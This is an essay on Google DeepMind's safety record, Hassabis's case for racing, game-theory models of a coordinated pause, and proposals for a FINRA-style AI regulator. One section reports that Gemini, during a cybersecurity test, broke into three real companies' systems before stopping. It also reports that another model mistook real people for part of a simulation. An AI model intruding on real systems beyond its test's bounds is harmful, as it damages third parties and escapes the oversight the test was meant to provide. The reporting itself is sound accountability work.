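On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, had organised the letter. It said that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests set "a dangerous precedent". Google told TIME that it had met its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous checks, including some by the UK's AISI and other outside testers. It also said that AISI had received Gemini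 2.5 Pro only after the public did.

Google can argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments, because the companies set no deadline there for publishing their results. That defence is weaker for the White House promise, which covered public releases and made no exception for experimental ones. In either case, a safety report published after millions of people have started using a model can't help anyone decide whether to release it, or whether to use it before the report appears.

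### Were later reports on time?

Google has since done much better with its main models. *Model cards*, a page on Google DeepMind's website, lists the date when the lab last published or updated each card. If that date is the model's release date, the card must have existed by then.

| Model | Public release | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First published 16 April 2025 |
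| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

Google called Gemini 3 Pro a preview, as it had some earlier models, but this time it published the model card anyway. The improvement suggests the public criticism worked.

After the release of Gemini 3 Pro, a comment on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog questioned why Google had not named the outside organisations that tested the model. Without those names, readers have little to rely on besides Google's word. The commenter argued that named testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer.

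Gemini 4 Carbon may be an exception to the better record. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity. On 23 November, 26 days later, the lab's list of model cards didn't include one for Carbon, though it included one dated 5 November for a smaller model. Google could have published the card elsewhere, or treated Carbon as a version of Argon that didn't need a new one. But earlier Gemini models had already triggered the alert for cyberattacks, so a separate account of Carbon's tests would be particularly useful.

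### Break-ins during a test

In May 2026, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing its hacking ability. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company in a closed environment. But the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had accidentally left the model connected to the internet.

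*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, and that it reportedly took no information. Claude Mythos 5 did worse in AISI's test, where it often wrongly concluded that real people were part of the simulation. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. Louis Slotin relied on a steady hand instead of proper spacers, and relying on a model's good judgement instead of a closed environment is a similar mistake.

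Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said that the same faults had caused similar incidents with other labs' models, that it had told the labs in late July, and that it had fixed all the known problems.

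TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for keeping the incidents quiet for months. If Irregular's dates are right, Google had known for about seven weeks, and for the two months before that it had not been told that its model had broken into anyone's systems. The delay in telling Google is worse from a scientific point of view, because Google was still developing new Gemini models at the time and couldn't learn from an accident it hadn't heard about.

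The seven weeks of silence did not violate the Framework. Under it, Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, but the company made no similar promise about accidents involving less capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed their own incidents that summer, so Google had examples to follow.

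### How outsiders rate the lab

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven companies had published about their tests by July 2025. For tests on biological and chemical weapons, the institute rated the level of detail high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons. Google had published numerical results and comparisons with other models for Gemini. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had published no biological or chemical weapons tests for its R1 model.

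The institute also grades companies' overall safety practices. For its December 2025 index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published narrower ratings of how well companies identify, measure and control serious risks.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
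|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Google DeepMind trails Anthropic and OpenAI in both ratings. It is well ahead of Meta in the first and slightly behind it in the second, so its position depends on what the raters measure. Both organisations rely heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive lab would score badly. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and its graders may be harsher than most.

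Both ratings came out before version 3.1 of the Framework and the long report on Argon, and SaferAI published its scores soon after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google DeepMind might well do better on disclosure today. Its weakest area in the December index was having a credible plan for keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as people. None of the eight companies got more than a D in that area.

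## If caution is right, why does the lab keep racing?

In April 2026 Hassabis told a London audience that he had a "gnawing feeling" that something mattered much more than the commercial race, namely getting AGI "safely over the line". Ahmed (2026), in *Forget the chatbot wars. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is thinking about*, reported the remark. Hassabis was running one of the labs in that race at the time. His reasons for staying in it, spread over several years of interviews, come to an argument in three steps:

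1. If one lab stops alone, the others carry on and AGI arrives anyway.
2. A careful lab can influence how AGI is built only while it has a frontier model of its own.
3. A careful lab should therefore keep up, and slow down only if the others do too.

The third step is a conditional pause. It costs a lab nothing until its rivals agree, so much depends on whether they ever would.

### Would stopping alone change anything?

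In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, but Hassabis refused. He told his biographer, Mallaby, that only the signatories would have stopped, that China would have had to stop too, and that nobody would have checked. Two months later, though, he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

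Hassabis also thought a long pause could make things worse. Chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and by its end a gifted programmer might have a data centre's worth of computing power at home. The world would then depend on "random actors" instead of a few labs whose leaders know each other.

The home computer is an exaggeration. If chips doubled in power for the same price every two years, they would be 32 times as powerful after ten years. A data centre with 30,000 of today's chips would still be over 900 times as powerful as one new chip. The worry makes more sense for the big labs, which could restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and might make a sudden leap.

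Hassabis is right that one lab can't make the others stop, but it may be able to slow them down by pausing. Google and OpenAI have each declared a code red after the other's success. If a rival's progress makes a lab speed up, a rival's pause should ease the pressure.

A lab can also slow the field by keeping its discoveries to itself. In January 2026, Hassabis said the decline of open research and a shortage of memory chips were holding AI back. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He thought the secrecy was a shame but understandable under so much commercial pressure.

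The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. If the leading lab pauses, AGI is delayed until the second lab gets there, but if a lab six months behind pauses, the date may not change. Google was roughly six months behind in coding in the summer of 2026, which makes the first step of the argument stronger for Google and the second step weaker.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has used the second step to explain why he stayed at Google. Mallaby told Executive Functions that Hassabis believed being part of Google's team and understanding the pressures on a company gave him a place in discussions where he could speak up for safety when it mattered. Mallaby found this "flimsy" because it amounted to asking people to trust Hassabis. Google no longer had the independent oversight that DeepMind's founders had once wanted.

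The same reasoning applies to the whole industry. A frontier lab's researchers can study dangerous abilities before anyone else has them, and governments and rivals have a reason to listen to its leaders.

People listened when Hassabis proposed a new body to test AI models in July 2026, even though Google's best model was late and behind its rivals. They did so partly because of his reputation, which came at least as much from AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize as from Gemini. This suggests a lab can fall somewhat behind without losing its influence.

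Google DeepMind probably couldn't drop out of the race altogether, though. If labs ever negotiate a slowdown, only those still building frontier models will have anything to offer. Bengio can criticise the race from outside, but he has no frontier model he could offer to stop training.

### What Hassabis offered at Davos

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about the third step at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. She asked whether he would advocate pausing work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too.

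"I think so," Hassabis replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He said he had always dreamed of a CERN-like effort as AGI approached. But even if one company, one country or the entire West paused, he said, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

At another session that week, he shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" than even his own forecasts might be good, so that society could get this right, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline too. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down.

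Amodei said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China. He said this would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out", according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, noted that supporting a pause on these terms is easy because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. He still chose Hassabis as the AI chief he would trust most, partly because international cooperation had long been a real goal for Hassabis.

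Wright's objection is fair, and the offer was also vague. Hassabis began by talking about a pause and ended with "minimum standards", which are much less demanding. Every lab could meet a minimum standard for releasing models while training stronger ones as fast as it liked. He also didn't mention his earlier worry that chips would improve during a pause, which would apply just as much if the whole world took part.

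### When is an offer to slow down enough?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show what it would take for the offer to work. The tables below show two hypothetical labs that each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for Lab A and the second is how good it is for Lab B. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for most of the argument.

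In the first table, a lab does best by racing while the other slows.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

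A promise to slow down won't hold here, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The labs need an outside penalty, which reduces the payoff for racing by *f*. Lab A then gets 4 − *f* from racing and 3 from slowing if Lab B slows, or 2 − *f* from racing and 1 from slowing if Lab B races. Slowing is better in both cases if *f* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of the labs that cheat, the penalty has to be greater than 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be greater than 10.

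In the second table, a lab gains less if it races alone than if every lab slows down, perhaps because its leaders think a rushed AGI would be dangerous for them too.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each lab does best by matching what the other does. If both slow or both race, that can last, because neither lab gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The labs don't need the threat of a penalty to slow, only good reason to expect each other to do so.

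If Lab A thinks Lab B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to Lab A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Slowing is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If a single racing lab is enough to spoil the agreement and five rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to slow for there to be an even chance that all five do.

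Even in this game, a public offer like the one at Davos is weak evidence. A lab that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise a slowdown it won't carry out. The labs need a way to see what the others are doing, such as inspections of their computers.

### Which table is closer to the truth?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the first table. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* does too, on the grounds that each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. But that description fits both tables. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each executive would most prefer to race while the others slowed, and none of them admits to wanting that.

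The labs' racing doesn't show which game they are in, because a lab that expects its rivals to race should race in either one. What a lab does when a rival slows would be more useful evidence. The nearest example came in July 2026, when Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Google doesn't seem to have slowed in response, and by mid-August it had begun to train Gemini 4. This is only weak evidence for the first table, because OpenAI had not asked anyone to join its pause and Google was trying to catch up.

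Many people inside the labs talk as if they were in the second game. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who believes that should have little desire to race alone after everyone else has stopped.

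Other evidence supports the first table. According to Nonzero, Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. A company that believes this could gain enormously by racing while its rivals wait. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of warning about AI in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

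Governments may be even further from the second game. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his remarks along with those of Hubinger and Bores.

Most likely, some lab leaders are in the second game and some investors and governments are in the first. If so, any agreement has to be designed for the first game. A single player who gains by racing can restart the race, because the willing labs will race too once they expect that player to. Inspections and penalties would burden the willing labs fairly little, and without them the agreement could be useless.

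Amodei's chip proposal is meant to avoid this problem by removing China from the game. He is confident that he and Hassabis could then work things out, but this assumes that their two companies, as well as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, are in the second game.

### A watchdog modelled on Wall Street's

At Davos, Hassabis said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world joined it. But six months later, in his essay of 14 July 2026, he proposed that the United States start without waiting for the rest of the world, by creating a standards body for frontier AI that other countries could later use as a starting point for shared rules.

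His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry helps write the rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and expel members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over important decisions, as the Cato Institute explained.

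The AI version would work like this:

- The body would set benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, wherever they come from and whether or not their weights are public. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
- Labs would at first share each frontier model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for safety testing.
- The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would consult the labs about them at first, but later build held-out tests of its own.
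- Once the process had proved itself, a frontier model would have to pass before a company could release it in the American market.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

The industry would probably pay most of the costs. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with a majority of independent members and to be running "before year-end".

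The voluntary phase would give labs some of the assurance they need in the second game, because each would know that the others were submitting their models. The compulsory phase would add the penalty they need in the first game, because a lab that refused to submit its models would lose the American market. Washington had just shown that it could impose such a penalty when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted something more orderly.

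But the penalty applies only to releasing a model, so a lab could submit a finished model for the 30-day review and train its successor in the meantime. The main Gemini releases have come about 161 days apart on average, so Google could probably fit the review into its existing schedule. The test might well keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would do little to slow the race.

Only the last item on the list would do that, and Hassabis gave it a single clause. He did not say who would decide on a slowdown, what test result would trigger it, or how anyone would check that the labs had complied. The idea is still valuable, because American competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree among themselves to hold back their products, and a body with federal backing might be able to arrange such an agreement.

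### Who liked it, and who didn't

Leaders of several rival AI companies praised the proposal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it, and that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

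Hassabis presented the essay as personal, but Lawfare noted that Google had proposed the same structure in June under the name "FARO". An industry that expects regulation has reason to prefer a regulator it funds and helps run.

Altman and Amodei had also published plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared with Hassabis's.

| Plan | Existing body it resembles | How it would control frontier models |
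|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body would review models voluntarily at first, and perhaps compulsorily later |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets as leverage |

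Amodei's plan is the strictest of the three domestically because it has no voluntary phase. Altman's plan deals most directly with other countries, which matter most to the argument that one lab or nation can't slow down alone.

Several critics attacked the choice of FINRA. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA never used the label. A consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities cases counted at least 13 brokerages that should have received it. A former head of enforcement said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules.

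An AI regulator could have the same trouble, and the trouble might be worse because there would be fewer firms to regulate. FINRA can expel one broker without losing much of its income, but a body funded by five or six labs would depend heavily on each of them.

Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory tests and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Steele (2026) argued in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulation could play a narrow role but not replace public oversight. A year earlier, the *Washington Examiner* had published a case from the right for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable private organisations using powers that belong to government.

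Kahn also pointed out that access to the American market doesn't matter to a foreign government building a model for its own army. Hassabis's penalty therefore has the least effect on the players most likely to be in the first game.

### From July to December

The plan moved quickly at first. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Bessent had helped to develop, for a FINRA-style regulator. The SEC would oversee the regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order inside the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later reported that the order had stalled.

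In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026) said the administration was still reportedly considering the body. Later that month, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Hassabis had wanted the body before the end of the year, but by early December there was no public sign that it was about to start work.

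The influence that is supposed to justify staying at the frontier has produced disappointing results here. Hassabis got a hearing from the White House and praise from nearly all his main rivals, but no binding rule followed within five months. Although five months is a short time in politics, it is a substantial part of the two or three years in which he expects AGI to arrive.

### Wrong rules and no rules

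Hassabis sounded less eager for regulation in October, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that bad rules were worse than none. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports him saying that it was completely wrong to regulate now, before people fully understood what they were regulating. The Paper reported that he also thought it wasn't enough to talk about AI's risks without offering workable solutions.

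These remarks can be reconciled with the July essay, in which Hassabis proposed a technical body that would start with voluntary tests, change them every few months and make them compulsory only once they worked. This would show what to regulate before any rules became binding. A law that fixed today's tests in place could be out of date within a year and might give people false confidence in models that passed them.

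The tone is still very different. In July he wrote that "urgent action is needed" and that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He treated poor understanding as a reason to act, but in October he treated it as a reason for lawmakers to wait.

Hassabis does not apply the October rule to the labs. If lawmakers should not regulate a technology before people understand it, it is hard to see why labs should build stronger versions of it before then. If only lawmakers have to wait, the labs will finish building the technology before lawmakers can start regulating it.

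### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to what Hassabis had imagined in 2022. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

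The main difference is that the body in Hassabis's July plan would test a finished model before the public could use it, while OpenAI's limits concern how capable a model may become at all. A lab that kept to those limits couldn't simply train the next model while it waited for permission to release the last one.

Labs would need a shared measure of capability to make this work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions. The measure is attractive because it gives labs a single figure to compare.

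Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

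So two rivals were at least discussing what they would measure, which is some progress towards the assurance that labs need in the second game. OpenAI's plan lacks the penalty that labs need in the first game, but Hassabis's plan includes one in its compulsory phase. The two plans would work better together, with OpenAI's limits on capability and an outside body that could inspect the labs and punish any that broke the limits.

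### Every lab can say the same

Hassabis gives three reasons for racing: the other labs won't stop, his lab would do more good at the frontier than outside it, and it would gladly slow down if everyone else did. OpenAI and Anthropic can both give the same reasons, and so could a lab that cared nothing for safety. When they all act on these reasons, they create the race that each uses to excuse its own part in it.

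This question is especially difficult for DeepMind because it helped start the race. Its founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few companies took the idea seriously, and sold the lab to Google four years later. Musk then co-founded OpenAI, and later xAI, partly because he worried about Google controlling extremely powerful AI, as Kahn noted. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with a focus on safety. Each new lab was meant to be safer than the last, but also increased the competition.

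Hassabis's defenders could reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and they would probably be right. Computing power was getting cheaper, and the transformer came from Google Brain, not DeepMind. But if DeepMind made the race start even a few years earlier, researchers lost time that Hassabis now wishes they had.

A better reply is that even if founding DeepMind was a mistake, closing it now would leave OpenAI running. An argument can be right even if careless people also use it. In both tables, racing is the best response for any lab that expects its rivals to race.

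Some people inside the labs no longer accept that reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he thought the company was trying its best.

Any lab can make this argument, so outsiders need other evidence to tell a careful lab from a careless one. The best evidence would be a commitment that requires the lab to give something up. A company could publish the exact terms of its conditional pause, including which labs would have to join, what they would stop doing and who would inspect them. It could let those inspectors examine its own computers before other labs agreed, and support laws that would bind it along with its rivals. The company could do all of this without stopping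 alone, so Hassabis's argument is not a reason to refuse.

Hassabis has not attached terms like these to his offer. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, who were not on stage at Davos when he said "I think so", now make the decisions about Google's models, so since August he could not carry out such terms himself.
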